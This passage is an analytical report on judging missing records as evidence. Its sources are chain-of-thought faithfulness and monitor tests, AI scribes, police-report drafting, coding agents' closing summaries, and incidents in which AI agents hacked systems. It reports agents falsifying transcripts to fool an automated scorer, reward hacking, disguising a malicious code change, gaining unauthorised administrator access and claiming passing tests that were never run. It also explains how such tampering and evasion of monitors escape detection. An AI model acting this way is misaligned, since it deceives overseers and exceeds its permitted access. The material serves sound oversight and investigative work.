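Young found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 74.8% of the time, against 39% in Anthropic's study. If the model's reasoning doesn't mention a hint, the odds that it used the hint would fall by a factor of about 4 using Young's figure and 1.6 using Anthropic's. Young suggests that the figures differ because the new hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgment.

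A LessWrong post, *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, found that the results depend heavily on which model judges the traces. With Claude 3 Opus, a judge from the same era as the original study, the result for DeepSeek-R1's traces was close to Anthropic's published number. The newer Claude Opus 4.8 found many more acknowledgements of the hint in the same traces.

In one case where the two judges disagreed, DeepSeek-R1 had to choose how a hospital should respond to a competent patient who refuses insulin. The hint was supposed grading code that gave the answer as B, seeking a legal guardian. The trace mentions the code several times, but its reasoning supports C, letting the patient refuse, and it ends with C. The model then answered B and gave reasons that didn't mention the code. Opus 4.8 counted this as an acknowledgement and Claude 3 Opus didn't. Either way, the step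 from C to B is missing. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) treats a mismatch between a trace and the final output as a separate problem from faithfulness, and one that needs its own tests.

Chance can also make an accurate trace look incomplete. A model's answer can vary between runs, so it may change to the hinted option for reasons unrelated to the hint, and a trace that doesn't mention the hint is then accurate. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, reduce this problem by running each question 30 times with the hint and 30 without. Suppose the model picks the hinted option in 21 of the runs with the hint and 3 of the runs without it. About 3 of the 21 would probably have happened without the hint, so even a perfectly faithful model might mention the hint in only 18 of them, or 86%.

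Guan and colleagues at OpenAI found such an error in their own earlier results. They had kept every question on which a change to the prompt seemed to have any positive effect. If the change does nothing, about half of the questions will still seem to show a positive effect by chance. In one test, which checks whether a monitor can tell that a model is deliberately underperforming, the monitor's score seemed to drop late in a training run. The model had mostly stopped underperforming by then, so there was little left for the monitor to detect. The researchers now use 60% of the runs to decide whether the effect is real and the other 40% to measure how often the monitor detects it.

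### Models released in 2026

The LessWrong post reran the hint experiment on thirty models, including Claude Fable 5 and several versions of GPT-5.6, and found that all of them still followed some wrong hints. Anthropic had reported in system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models, that newer models rarely used the hints, which would make the test uninformative. An automated research system built at Redwood Research did most of the work under human direction, and the post states about 85% confidence in its basic conclusions.

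Every model's traces acknowledged wrong hints more often than correct ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Part of the gap arose because models would sometimes have reached the correct answer without the hint. Excluding questions that a model sometimes solved unaided, about 41% of the relevant set, reduced the gap to 19 points. Young cites a similar result from Cornish and Rogers, that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If an agent used a leaked answer that happened to be right, a trace that doesn't mention the leak may be almost no evidence that the agent solved the problem itself.

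The GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints more often than most models, but the hints rarely appeared in the summaries of their reasoning. The researchers could read only these summaries, so either the models or the summariser may have left the hints out.

OpenAI can read the full traces of its own models. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's traces contain less evidence of misbehaviour than those of GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because they are shorter and more often empty or nearly empty. When OpenAI compares traces of the same length, the difference largely disappears in some tests but remains in others. In the test Health Queries: Patient Opinion, a change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but the reason in the trace seemed unrelated to the change. Astra mentioned the change in its final answers more often than Sol did, so an investigator should read the answer as well as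 the trace.

Young found the opposite pattern in other models. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of traces mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI's open-weight model, the figures were 93% and 0%, so the absence of the hint from a final answer had no value as evidence. Young describes this as suppression, but the prompt called for exactly one answer, so the model may have left out an explanation because nobody had requested one.

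An empty trace needs separate treatment. Suppose a model acknowledges an influence in 60% of the runs where it is present, and 30% of the model's traces are empty whether or not the influence is present. Among the traces with text, the acknowledgement rate is then 86% (60 divided by 70). A trace with text that doesn't mention the influence lowers the odds that the influence was present by a factor of 7, while an empty trace leaves those odds unchanged. An investigator who used the overall rate of 60% for both would divide the odds by 2.5, which is too little for the first trace and too much for the second.

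### Steps that are too hard to do without writing

A model may write down a reasoning step because it tends to, or because it can't complete the task otherwise. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) calls these the propensity and the necessity to externalise reasoning, and criticises the usual faithfulness tests for not separating them. A model can follow a professor's suggestion without writing anything, because doing so takes no working out. For a long calculation, it may need to write down intermediate results and read them back.

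In August 2025, METR gave models clues to questions they couldn't otherwise answer. METR found that when a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, the trace almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to detect that use (*June August 2025 progress report*, 2025). It also found evidence that such monitoring works better for more complex reasoning.

An omission from a model's written reasoning is stronger evidence about some kinds of act than others. A hiring agent can reject an applicant because of the applicant's name in a single step, and its trace may give other reasons without mentioning the name. The omission is therefore only weak evidence that the name played no part. An agent that moved money through five accounts while keeping each transfer below a reporting limit would probably have to work out the amounts somewhere. A full trace with no such calculation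 would be substantial evidence against that plan, unless the agent did the sums in a script or a tool call.

A long plan gives a model more chances to mention it in its written reasoning. If the model mentions each step only 25% of the time, and the omissions are independent, it will leave out every step of a ten-step plan about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰). But if the model habitually leaves out a certain kind of step, the omissions aren't independent, and it may leave out all ten.

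Researchers can test whether a model needs its written steps by altering them. Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut traces short and removed steps to see whether the answers changed. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) instead inserts errors into the trace and checks whether they affect what the model writes next. If the model reaches the right answer despite a wrong intermediate result, it probably wasn't relying on that step. The paper finds that whether a model relies on the text depends partly on how difficult the task is.

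But what counts as difficult changes with each model. OpenAI's system card for Astra includes a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had models answer mathematics problems without written reasoning. Astra's time horizon, based on the difficulty of problems it solves half the time, was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. UK AISI warns that the estimate may be too high if Astra had seen some of the problems in training. If the figure is roughly right, Astra can skip many steps that Sol had to write down, and METR's 2025 result will apply to fewer of Astra's actions.

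An investigator should therefore test the disputed step on the model involved in the incident, with written reasoning turned off. If the model can still do it, the step's absence from the trace is weak evidence. Outside investigators can't easily run this test on Astra because OpenAI has no current plans to let customers turn its reasoning off completely.

### OpenAI's monitorability tests

In *Monitoring Monitorability*, published in December 2025, OpenAI's researchers measured something more practical than faithfulness. A model performs a task, and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did. The researchers then compare the monitor's answer with the truth. They used three types of test:

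- In an intervention test, they change something, for example by adding a hint, and ask whether the change influenced the answer.
- In a process test, the task has only a few possible solutions, such as a mathematics problem that requires a certain theorem, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
- In an outcome-property test, they ask about something they can measure separately, such as whether a coding agent cheated to pass its tests.

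Each test also varies whether the monitor sees only the trace, only the actions and outputs, or everything. Monitors that could read the traces did substantially better than those limited to actions, and they generally did better when the traces were longer. OpenAI reports the same pattern in its 2026 tests of Astra. Traces therefore contain useful information about what a model did, even though they leave things out.

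The suite's main score, g-mean², basically multiplies the rate at which a monitor detects the behaviour when it is present by the rate at which it correctly reports nothing when it is absent. A monitor that always raised an alarm would score zero, because its second rate would be zero. But an investigator interpreting an omission needs to know the two rates separately. Suppose one monitor detects the behaviour in 80% of runs that contain it and correctly reports nothing in 90% of runs without it, and another has those figures reversed. Both score 72%. When the first monitor finds nothing, the odds that the behaviour was present fall by a factor of 4.5 (90 divided by 20), compared with a factor of 8 (80 divided by 10) for the second.

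### Whether a clean trace is evidence of innocence

*CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) argues against treating a written trace as an explanation of how a model reached its answer. It estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought also treat it as a way to interpret models. The share was higher in some fields where mistakes are dangerous, such as autonomous systems (17 of 27 papers). On this view, if an agent is accused of acting for a hidden reason, a trace that gives only respectable reasons is weak evidence that it didn't. The hint experiments support this for simple influences on a model's answer.

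METR and OpenAI emphasise that an incomplete trace can still reveal a lot. Guan and colleagues argue that requiring complete faithfulness is too strict and may be impossible to test. They would rather know whether a reader can work out what the model did. A trace can omit hundreds of small causes and still describe a plan to break into a server.

The two sides mostly address different questions, so an investigator can accept both positions. A trace that doesn't mention a suggestion, a bias or a remembered answer should barely change the odds that it influenced the model. But if a plan is too complex for the model to carry out without writing, a complete raw trace with no sign of it is good evidence against the plan. Cases between these two are harder to judge, and Astra's results suggest they are more common than they were a year ago.

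In the Hugging Face incident, the agents' traces revealed complex plans. The agents believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts, and at least 20% of the agents Wijk and colleagues studied expressed clear interest in altering the transcripts. Earlier estimates were around 50%, but they used looser criteria that also counted some other kinds of tampering with the scorer. The agents seemed interested only in changing the record of their actions, not in disguising their reasoning. They wrote openly about faking evidence, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read their reasoning too.

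Wijk and colleagues aren't sure why. OpenAI tries not to train its models on the content of their reasoning, so the agents may have learned that scorers ignore it. The agents may also have got the idea from the published paper on the test, or from general knowledge of how such scorers work. One agent wrote, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?"

This finding supports using the traces to reconstruct the incident, but it comes from the traces themselves, so an agent that shaped its reasoning without writing about it would have looked uninterested in doing so. The agents were also trying to fool an automated scorer, and agents that expected people to read their reasoning might have behaved differently.

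### Ordinary reasons a step is missing

The simplest innocent explanation for a missing step is that it was routine. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that does long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. The trace is not completely faithful, but anyone who knows the multiplication table can follow it. Similarly, a coding agent may open a settings file without first writing that it needs to. If the tool call is in the transcript, the missing sentence is no reason for suspicion.

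Summarising can remove a step that the model did write. Suppose a model mentions an influence in 80% of the raw traces where that influence affected it, and the summariser keeps half of those mentions. Only 40% of the summaries will then mention it. Finding no mention in a summary therefore divides the odds that the influence was present by less than 2, compared with 5 for a raw trace.

When UK AISI tested Astra through the interface available to users, up to 80% of reasoning summaries were missing from long simulated cyberattacks. Suppose the mention in the last example would have appeared in only one summary, and each summary has a 20% chance of being available. The chance of finding the mention then falls from 40% to 8%, and not finding it multiplies the odds by 0.92. Investigators should treat a missing summary as a gap in the record, since the model may have written a full trace at that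 point.

Even professional evaluators don't always get the raw text of a model's reasoning. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had access to Astra's reasoning for two days but not to GPT-5.6 Sol's, so it compared Astra with the older GPT-5.5.

*Redaction* limits what the public can read. Wijk and colleagues gave OpenAI a private report with more than 100 raw excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the published version to thirty, citing intellectual property, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They put the paraphrases in curly brackets, which shows readers where the agents' exact words are missing. A word missing from a paraphrase may well have been in the original.

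*Truncation* can happen when a model writes the trace or when somebody analyses it. Young allowed up to 16,384 reasoning tokens per question, and a model that reached this limit would have had to stop before finishing its reasoning. For cases that the keyword search didn't settle, Young gave a panel of three judge models only 4,000 characters of each trace, or roughly 1,000 tokens. The median trace from OLMo-3-7B-Think was 3,818 tokens, so the panel would have seen only about a quarter of it and could easily have missed a hint mentioned in the rest.

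A reader can also overlook a step because of how the model worded it. UK AISI found Astra's reasoning generally understandable, but more compressed than earlier models' reasoning and with more unclear phrases. Keyword searches are especially likely to miss steps. Dubois and colleagues looked for refusals in agent transcripts by searching for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry", and found that models often refused without using those words.

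In OpenAI's tests with impossible coding tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol tended to describe its cheating as bypassing a constraint, while Astra often described the same kind of workaround as ordinary code modularisation (splitting a program into parts). An investigator who searched the reasoning traces for "bypass" would probably find Sol's workarounds but miss Astra's.

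## Omissions in notes and reports written by AI

AI systems also write records that people rely on later, such as notes on medical visits, police reports of arrests, and agents' summaries of their completed work. As with a log, the strength of an omission as evidence depends on how often the system leaves out things that happened.

### The rule "not documented, not done"

Hospitals teach their staff that "if it wasn't documented, it wasn't done," in the words of a slide from Denver Health's *chart this not that*. *If It Was Not Charted, It Was Not Done* (Adams, 2007) explains that lawyers use the rule too, offering a missing entry to show that a clinician neglected to do something, or to cast doubt on a witness who remembers it being done.

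The rule depends on clinicians' habit of recording what they do. A nurse who gives a drug normally writes it down, partly so that the next nurse doesn't give it again. If a nurse records 95% of doses, a missing entry divides the odds that the nurse gave the dose by 20, just as it would in a log that captures 95% of events.

Human records are often much less complete than that. For *Lost in transcription* (2025), Treloar, Ting and colleagues filmed 135 surgical ward rounds at two hospitals and compared the discussions with the notes, which interns usually write. The notes left out 28.3% of the 1,230 major points, those whose omission could seriously affect the patient or delay discharge. At that rate, a point's absence from the notes lowers the odds that the team discussed it by a factor of only about 3.5. It also matters who wrote the note, since the share of major points recorded correctly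 ranged from 35.5% to 88.9% across interns.

### AI scribes

An AI scribe listens to a medical visit and drafts the note, which the clinician then edits and signs. At the University of California, Davis, 31 physicians used one for 7,545 notes in July and August 2024. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports that the physicians reviewed 356 of the drafts, usually on the day of the visit. In 18% of them, the scribe had left out something the physician would have included. Most of these omissions were minor, but seven drafts (2%) had one that could have caused serious harm. One draft left out a patient's discussion of weight loss, fatigue and a change of medication. The physicians were working from memory, so they would not have noticed the omission of anything they had forgotten.

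*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) used transcripts instead of memory. The study ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes, which produced 565 notes. AI models searched the notes for errors, and a panel of models then rejected every finding it could defensibly refute. Of the notes, 31.3% had at least one confirmed error of any kind, and 15.4% had a confirmed omission.

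These rates depend heavily on the reviewers' standard. When Fox and colleagues rechecked a fifth of the notes, reviewers confirmed 9.3% of the suspected errors under a strict instruction and 79% under a lenient one. A physician reviewed nine findings that the strict panel had rejected and judged all nine to be real errors.

The 18% and 15.4% figures don't give the chance that a note leaves out a particular fact, because each note covers many facts. A study by Asgari and colleagues, which Fox and colleagues cite, comes closer. In it, 50 doctors found that AI-written notes omitted 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts. If that rate applied to a disputed statement, its absence from the note would divide the odds that somebody said it by 29. The rate for important facts is probably higher, because conversations contain many sentences that no note needs.

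AI scribes may therefore leave out less of what people say than a hurried intern does. They weaken the rule mainly because it concerns what clinicians do, and a scribe that works from audio can't record an examination that nobody mentions. In an invented example, a doctor who examines a patient's feet says the result aloud 60% of the time, and the scribe keeps 95% of those remarks. Drafts then include 57% of the examinations. If the doctor notices and adds 20% of the missing ones, the signed notes include about 66%. A missing entry then divides the odds that the doctor examined the feet by about 3. It would divide them by 20 if the doctor wrote the notes personally and recorded 95% of examinations.

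Doctors may miss many omissions when they review the notes. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) warns that clinicians may be less likely to notice missing information than visible mistakes. In the Davis pilot, physicians left 14.9% of the 960 notes with editing data unchanged. An unchanged note may have needed no edits, or the physician may not have read it carefully.

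An investigator also needs to know which product wrote the note. In Fox and colleagues' test, one scribe's notes from 22 consultations left out the diagnosis that the doctor had told the patient, and this happened with both templates tested. If this scribe's notes omit a diagnosis at several visits in a row, the product may be the cause, so the omissions shouldn't count as independent evidence that the doctor never made one.

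AI-written notes can also record events that didn't happen. Two of the three scribes described physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations, where none could have taken place.

### When the audio is gone

Suppose a clinic deletes each visit's audio after the clinician signs the note. This protects patients' privacy, and because the clinic does it every time, the missing audio isn't evidence of what happened at any particular visit. But if the clinic also keeps no transcript or draft, nobody can tell whether a fact is missing from the note because no one said it, the AI scribe left it out, or the clinician cut it.

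Fox and colleagues needed the transcripts to confirm their findings. In one consultation, the doctor told the patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, but the note contained only the advice that followed. Without the transcript, the doctor would seem to have given advice without reaching a diagnosis. In another, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, but the note recorded a definite aspirin allergy, which would look like any other allergy entry to someone reading only the note.

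An AI scribe's notes can repeat an interpreter's omissions, which a recording or transcript of only the English side of the visit would not reveal. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two scribes on simulated visits in which an interpreter left out parts of what people said. Of nine such omissions, six carried over into one scribe's notes and seven into the other's.

Testing the scribe later can't fully replace the audio of the visit. Fox and colleagues could not get a version number for any of the three products, so an investigator may be unable to tell whether the software has changed since then.

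### Police reports and Draft One

Draft One, made by the body-camera company Axon, uses AI to draft police reports from the audio that officers' cameras record. The officer edits the draft, signs a statement that it is accurate, and submits it or copies it into the department's records system. An investigation published in July 2025 by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, found that Draft One did not save the AI's first draft, which disappeared when the officer closed the window.

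An Axon product manager said the company designed Draft One not to keep drafts because it didn't want to create "more disclosure headaches" for police and attorneys' offices. Another Axon employee compared the product to a word processor, since nobody expects officers to save every draft they type. For departments that use another company's records system, Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) says the purpose is also to avoid storing reports outside that system.

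EFF rejects the comparison with a word processor because a Draft One report has two authors, the software and the officer. Without the first draft, nobody can tell which of them wrote a false statement or left out an important fact, and an officer who lied could blame the AI. Departments also can't measure how often officers correct the drafts.

California has since required police agencies to keep the AI's first draft for as long as they keep the official report. They must also keep an audit trail showing who used the AI and which footage they used. The governor signed these requirements into law as SB 524 on 10 October 2025, according to Police1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing*. The bill added section 13663 to the California Penal Code, which took effect on 1 January 2026 and was still current in late August.

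A reviewer who has the footage, the first draft and the final report can often work out where an omission arose:

| Fact in the footage | In the first draft | In the final report | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | The AI left it out and the officer didn't add it |
| Yes | Yes | No | The officer removed it |
| Yes | No | Yes | The officer added it |

Axon now offers a setting that keeps first drafts, but it is off by default. Axon says this is to avoid storing drafts before a department has updated its policies. If a California report from 2026 has no first draft, an investigator should check whether the setting was on before suspecting deletion. In early 2025 the product did not keep first drafts, so a missing draft from that period is expected. Another optional setting deletes drafts along with the footage they came from. Axon advises departments that keep reports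 longer than footage not to use it, and in California using it could break the law.

Axon's software saves the draft but not the officer's later edits, or any details the officer dictated or typed before generating it. According to the guide, a draft can also include only what someone said aloud. If the video shows a knife on a table but no one mentions it, the knife's absence from the draft is not evidence that the officer didn't see it.

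Draft One marks some of the gaps it detects with an "INSERT" placeholder, and the officer must fill in or delete each one before submitting the report. If the first draft has a placeholder for a suspect's injuries and the final report doesn't mention injuries, the officer had a prompt to describe them and didn't. That omission is more informative than one where the draft had no placeholder, though the officer may have had nothing to add.

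Departments can also have the software insert absurd sentences that officers must find and remove, such as one about a spy network of highly trained squirrels. This tests whether officers notice text that doesn't belong in the report, but not whether they would notice an omission.

### An agent's summary of its own work

When a coding agent finishes a task, it usually writes a closing message about what it did. Many users read this message instead of the transcript. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared closing messages with transcripts in 5,115 sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection of real coding sessions. On average, the closing message referred to only 9.4% of the agent's actions.

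Most of this omission is unavoidable, because a typical session had 59 actions and a typical message made four claims. When a message doesn't mention an action, the odds that the agent took it fall by only about 9%, so the omission is almost no evidence that the agent didn't take it. This figure is an average that includes many routine steps, such as opening files, and agents may mention deletions more often.

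Actions outside the original plan may be especially easy to miss. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that the further an agent departed from its stated plan, the more its closing message resembled the plan rather than what it had done. Their measure compared broad types of action, such as reading and writing, so it doesn't show how often agents fail to report a particular action that nobody requested.

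A summary can also leave out the fact that nobody tested the work. In one session, the agent wrote "All tests pass", but its log showed only text searches of the test files. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from SWE-chat against the records of the work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37%). Of a separate set of 339 claims that agents withdrew or corrected after users challenged them, 69% overstated success.

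Sometimes the agent has evidence of failure. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) examined 300 failed attempts at coding tasks. In at least 43 of them (14%), a test that failed in the final grading had also failed the last time it appeared in the agent's own test output. A complete summary of those attempts would have mentioned that failure.

Other experiments found that agents rarely hide failures they have seen. *Truthgate* (2026) gave a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, coding tasks with contradictory tests that could not all pass. In 36 runs, the model never submitted work as done while hiding a failure, which suggests a true rate below about 8% for that setup. In nine runs it edited the contradictory test and submitted the work as done, but it disclosed the edit each time. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) tested 14 combinations of models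 and harnesses, and most never reported a job as done after taking a shortcut.

These results are compatible with Yang and colleagues' 37%, which counts any claim that went beyond the evidence, even if the agent had seen no failure. The experiments also used small tasks, while the SWE-chat sessions came from developers' real projects. If a summary doesn't mention failed tests, the most useful next step is to check whether the log contains a test run.

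### Checking a sample against the source

The best check for all of these records is to compare a random sample with its sources: the audio for a medical note, the footage for a police report, and the transcript for an agent's summary. The sample should come from all the records, not only those that led to complaints, because complaints may be more common where something is missing.

Reviewers should start with the source and list what the record ought to contain before reading the record. A reviewer who starts with the note and checks each sentence against the audio will find invented statements but can easily miss omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a companion paper to the scribe study, reports a similar weakness in AI reviewers. Reviewers should also agree beforehand on what counts as an omission, since the standard can change the result as much as it did for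 Fox and colleagues.

Reviewers should measure the omission rate for the kind of fact in dispute. Suppose they listen to 50 randomly chosen visits in which a patient answered a question about allergies, and the notes leave out the answer in four. The omission rate is 8%, so when a note has no answer, the odds that the patient gave one fall by a factor of about 12. With a sample this small, the true rate could be from about 3% to 19%, and the factor from about 5 to 30.

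A clinic that deletes its audio can still do this by picking some visits at random, with the patients' consent, and reviewing their recordings before deleting them. It has to choose the visits before anyone knows which notes will matter, and repeat the check whenever the vendor updates the scribe.

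## Gaps caused by the agent itself

An agent can destroy records of its own work, sometimes to hide what it did. Before attributing a gap to concealment, an investigator needs evidence that the agent had access to the record, that it acted on it, and that it did so to hide something. People often treat evidence for one of these as evidence for all three.

### Reach, action and aim

In a hypothetical case, a company asks a coding agent to repair its billing program. The next day the program charges a customer twice, and the debug log from the repair is missing.

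Whether the agent could reach the log depends mostly on permissions. The investigator should check which account the agent ran under, whether that account could delete the file, and what passwords or keys the agent had found. Access also depends on what writes the record and where. If the harness saves the transcript on another machine, an agent could delete every file it can see and leave the transcript intact.

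The best evidence that an agent deleted a record is a tool call, a command history or a system log that shows the deletion. The file must also have existed before the command and been gone afterwards. If an agent wrote in its reasoning that it wanted to delete a log, that is evidence of a wish, but the attempt may have failed or never happened.

The *aim* is usually the hardest to establish, because coding agents delete files for many ordinary reasons, such as removing temporary files, freeing disk space, or resetting a test environment. A log can also disappear as a side effect when the agent deletes the folder that contains it. The reasoning the agent wrote just before the deletion is useful evidence. It also helps to know whether the user had asked for a clean-up, whether the agent deleted only the log of the faulty repair or everything in the folder, and whether it mentioned the deletion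 afterwards.

The investigator can also measure how often the agent deletes such logs when it has nothing to hide. Suppose it deletes the log in 40 of 100 runs where the repair goes well, and in 60 of 100 where it makes the billing mistake. About 40 of those 60 deletions would probably have happened anyway, so hiding the mistake could explain at most a third of them. If it instead deleted the log in only one of the 100 good runs, ordinary tidying would explain almost none of the 60 deletions.

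An agent may aim to hide something from a person, another agent or an automated check. Whether a court would treat that aim as the operator's intent is a separate question.

### Who the Hugging Face agents were trying to mislead

About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained tool calls whose record did not match what ran. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because their automated search missed several cases they found in other ways.

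Wherever the investigators saw an agent write about why it wanted to alter its transcript, its purpose was to mislead the automated scorer, not a person. The agents' instructions allowed them to use only one specified flaw to obtain a secret code from a target program. Many had been given tasks where this was impossible, but they had worked out how to generate the code without the flaw. They expected the scorer to find this in their transcripts and fail them.

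OpenAI hadn't set up a scorer that read transcripts, so the agents could have passed by just submitting the code. Someone looking only at OpenAI's settings might have concluded that the agents had no reason to falsify anything. To judge an agent's motive, an investigator needs to know what the agent had read about the checks it faced, even if that information was wrong.

The investigators also searched for attempts to deceive people and found only rare, fairly weak examples. The clearest were aimed at Hugging Face and other hacking targets. One agent submitted a malicious code change to a private Hugging Face repository and labelled it "Temporary CI network diagnostics", apparently to make it look harmless. The finding about scorers therefore applies to the agents' transcripts, not to everything they wrote.

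Wijk and colleagues had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. Its first account of the malicious code change didn't make clear that the change was deceptive. A second Sol agent reviewed the case and suggested that the first account might have *overstated* the problem, because other agents had approved the change. A model with this tendency could easily miss signs that an agent intended to deceive people.

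The agents' aim helps explain why they made the false entries, but it doesn't make those entries more reliable, because a false result written for a scorer will also mislead a human reader.

The same incident also produced several kinds of missing record, and the agents' part in them varied:

| Missing record | Could agents reach it? | Did they act on it? | Was hiding the aim? |
|---|---|---|---|
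| Parts of transcripts wiped by container resets | Only if they could force a reset | They tried, apparently without success | Some wanted to erase evidence that a scorer might read |
| Log files inside agents' own containers | Yes | Yes, some agents edited or deleted them | Yes, from a scorer |
| The end of one transcript, after a risky experiment | Yes | Yes, the agent probably crashed its own run | Probably not, since it was testing how to force a reset |
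| Messages on the board used before 6 July | Yes, an agent gained administrator access to the server on 26 June | No, OpenAI replaced the server | Nothing suggests it |

Only the log files meet all three conditions, and losing them did not affect the transcripts that the investigators read, because a separate system recorded those. Some of the agents suspected this. Before deleting files, one reasoned that the scorer "likely still sees raw, but perhaps deletion helps."

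The pattern of resets suggests a fault or some other outside cause. They came in waves that affected many agents, and the largest waves surprised the agents that were trying to predict them. But an investigator could be misled into blaming the agents, because some of them wanted a reset to wipe their recent history, and resets did wipe parts of transcripts.

### Would a successful erasure have left any sign?

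Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that a transcript might look normal if an agent had erased its tracks completely, but they think large-scale erasure was unlikely. All the false entries they found were small, obvious tests. They argue that tampering that removes all evidence of itself goes far beyond such tests, and that if agents had tried to progress from one to the other, some cases of intermediate severity should have turned up, but they found none.

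This argument relies on missing evidence, so its strength depends on how many intermediate cases a successful erasure would have left and how likely the search was to find them. Suppose it would have left ten, and the search had an independent 50% chance of finding each. The chance of missing all ten is about 0.1%, so finding none would divide the odds of a successful erasure by about 1,000. With only two cases, the chance of missing both is 25%, so finding neither would divide the odds by 4. If the search couldn't recognise this kind of tampering at all, finding none wouldn't change the odds.

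The agents' behaviour supports the investigators' argument. At least a dozen agents helped develop the methods for falsifying tool calls, and nearly a hundred tried them. They announced their progress on the message board, and several seem to have crashed their own runs in the process. By the end of 9 July, the day the first widely shared method appeared, at least 30 transcripts contained altered results. Agents trying to erase whole transcripts would probably have left similar failures and announcements, and an agent that succeeded would have had to remove the traces from other agents' transcripts as well as its own.

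The investigators also traced a random sample of messages from the message board and found a record of the action behind nearly every one. If agents had deleted many of the records of actions that posted messages, many messages would probably have had no match. This check can't detect changes to the records of actions that left nothing on the board.

The argument is much weaker for a single agent that found a method and told nobody. Wijk and colleagues also admit they didn't search the board thoroughly for claims of success. A forced reset would have removed the evidence that an agent had forced it and the agent's memory of doing so. The investigators are still relatively confident that no agent had forced a reset by 13 July, because the agents put a lot of effort into resets and had a long record of failure.

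The agents gained more access after 13 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure and credentials for several internal systems. By 19 July they had administrator rights on the cluster that ran the message board, and OpenAI saved the investigators' copy of the board on 20 July. Agents could therefore have changed old messages before anyone copied them. Wijk and colleagues think this is unlikely, partly because the agents had little reason to do it, but had no transcripts from those days to check.

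OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to their attempts to complete cybersecurity tests. Its technical report begins its lessons for alignment with reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the test's designers didn't intend. This fits the motive in the transcripts. But an agent trying to get a better score would have had as much reason to alter records after 13 July as before, and by then it might have had the access to do it.

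### A mailbox that expired

Wijk and colleagues could read the agents' reasoning. Investigators with only public records have much less evidence of an agent's aim. *Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026) describes an investigation of this kind that the forensics company Asymmetric Security carried out over a weekend. The company examined reports that OpenAI agents had targeted the Australian government and other organisations between March and September 2026.

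The agents seemed to have been given research tasks, such as finding Australian prescription statistics. When their own tools couldn't retrieve something, they used public web services to fetch it, including a scanning service that opens a link in a browser and publishes a report on what happened. They also tried to create accounts using disposable email addresses. One of these mailboxes expired after 48 hours, and its messages can't be recovered.

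Majid and colleagues write that some of the agents' tactics "left records erased or inaccessible", so public information alone can't rule out access to sensitive data. Some press coverage presented this effect of the tactics as their purpose. Smalley (2026), in *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites*, writes that the software used unusual tactics "to erase records of the activity". The Straits Times' headline, *Rogue OpenAI agents covered up tracks after hacking government websites, report says* (2026), goes further, although a photo caption in the article notes that Asymmetric couldn't determine whether the cover-up was deliberate. Pippa Thompson, one of the company's founders, told the Financial Times only that it was "possible" the agents were deliberately covering their tracks.

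The expired mailbox is weak evidence of concealment. The agents could choose which mailbox they used, but the messages disappeared because the mailbox expired, and nothing made public shows an agent deleting them. An agent that wanted to hide its activity might choose a disposable mailbox, but so might one that only needed to receive a confirmation email. If both would choose it about equally often, the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The agents' use of the scanning service is some evidence against a general plan to hide, because the service published searchable reports of what they did. But they may have had no more private way to get the same result.

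It would help more to know, for example, whether an agent deleted messages before they expired or passed over a permanent mailbox that was just as easy to open. The reasoning traces might show a motive directly, if OpenAI still has them.

One of the missing records in this investigation was a message that an agent posted on a public wiki on 21 June, asking others for prescription data and ways to retrieve it. A wiki administrator later deleted the page, and Majid and colleagues could read it only because another site had kept a copy. If the administrator's role had been unknown, the deletion might have looked like the agent's work.

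The statement that nobody can rule out access to sensitive data means that the missing records could have contained evidence of such access, not that the gap makes it likely. In the surviving records, Majid and colleagues found requests for files that might expose private settings and an attempt to make a US Department of Education database return extra rows, but no evidence that either worked. The agents did get data from test versions of some websites, but as far as the company knows, all of it was already public.

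OpenAI told the Financial Times that it was investigating, and that much of the activity involved "routine research tasks" using publicly available information. This agrees with most of what Majid and colleagues found, but "much of" allows for exceptions. Smalley reports that OpenAI had apologised to Australia three days earlier for its software hacking the country's Medicare programme and accessing some non-public information. That admission is a better reason than the expired mailbox to take the possibility seriously. Smalley also notes that no outside experts had confirmed Asymmetric's findings at the time.

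### What an agent's own explanation is worth

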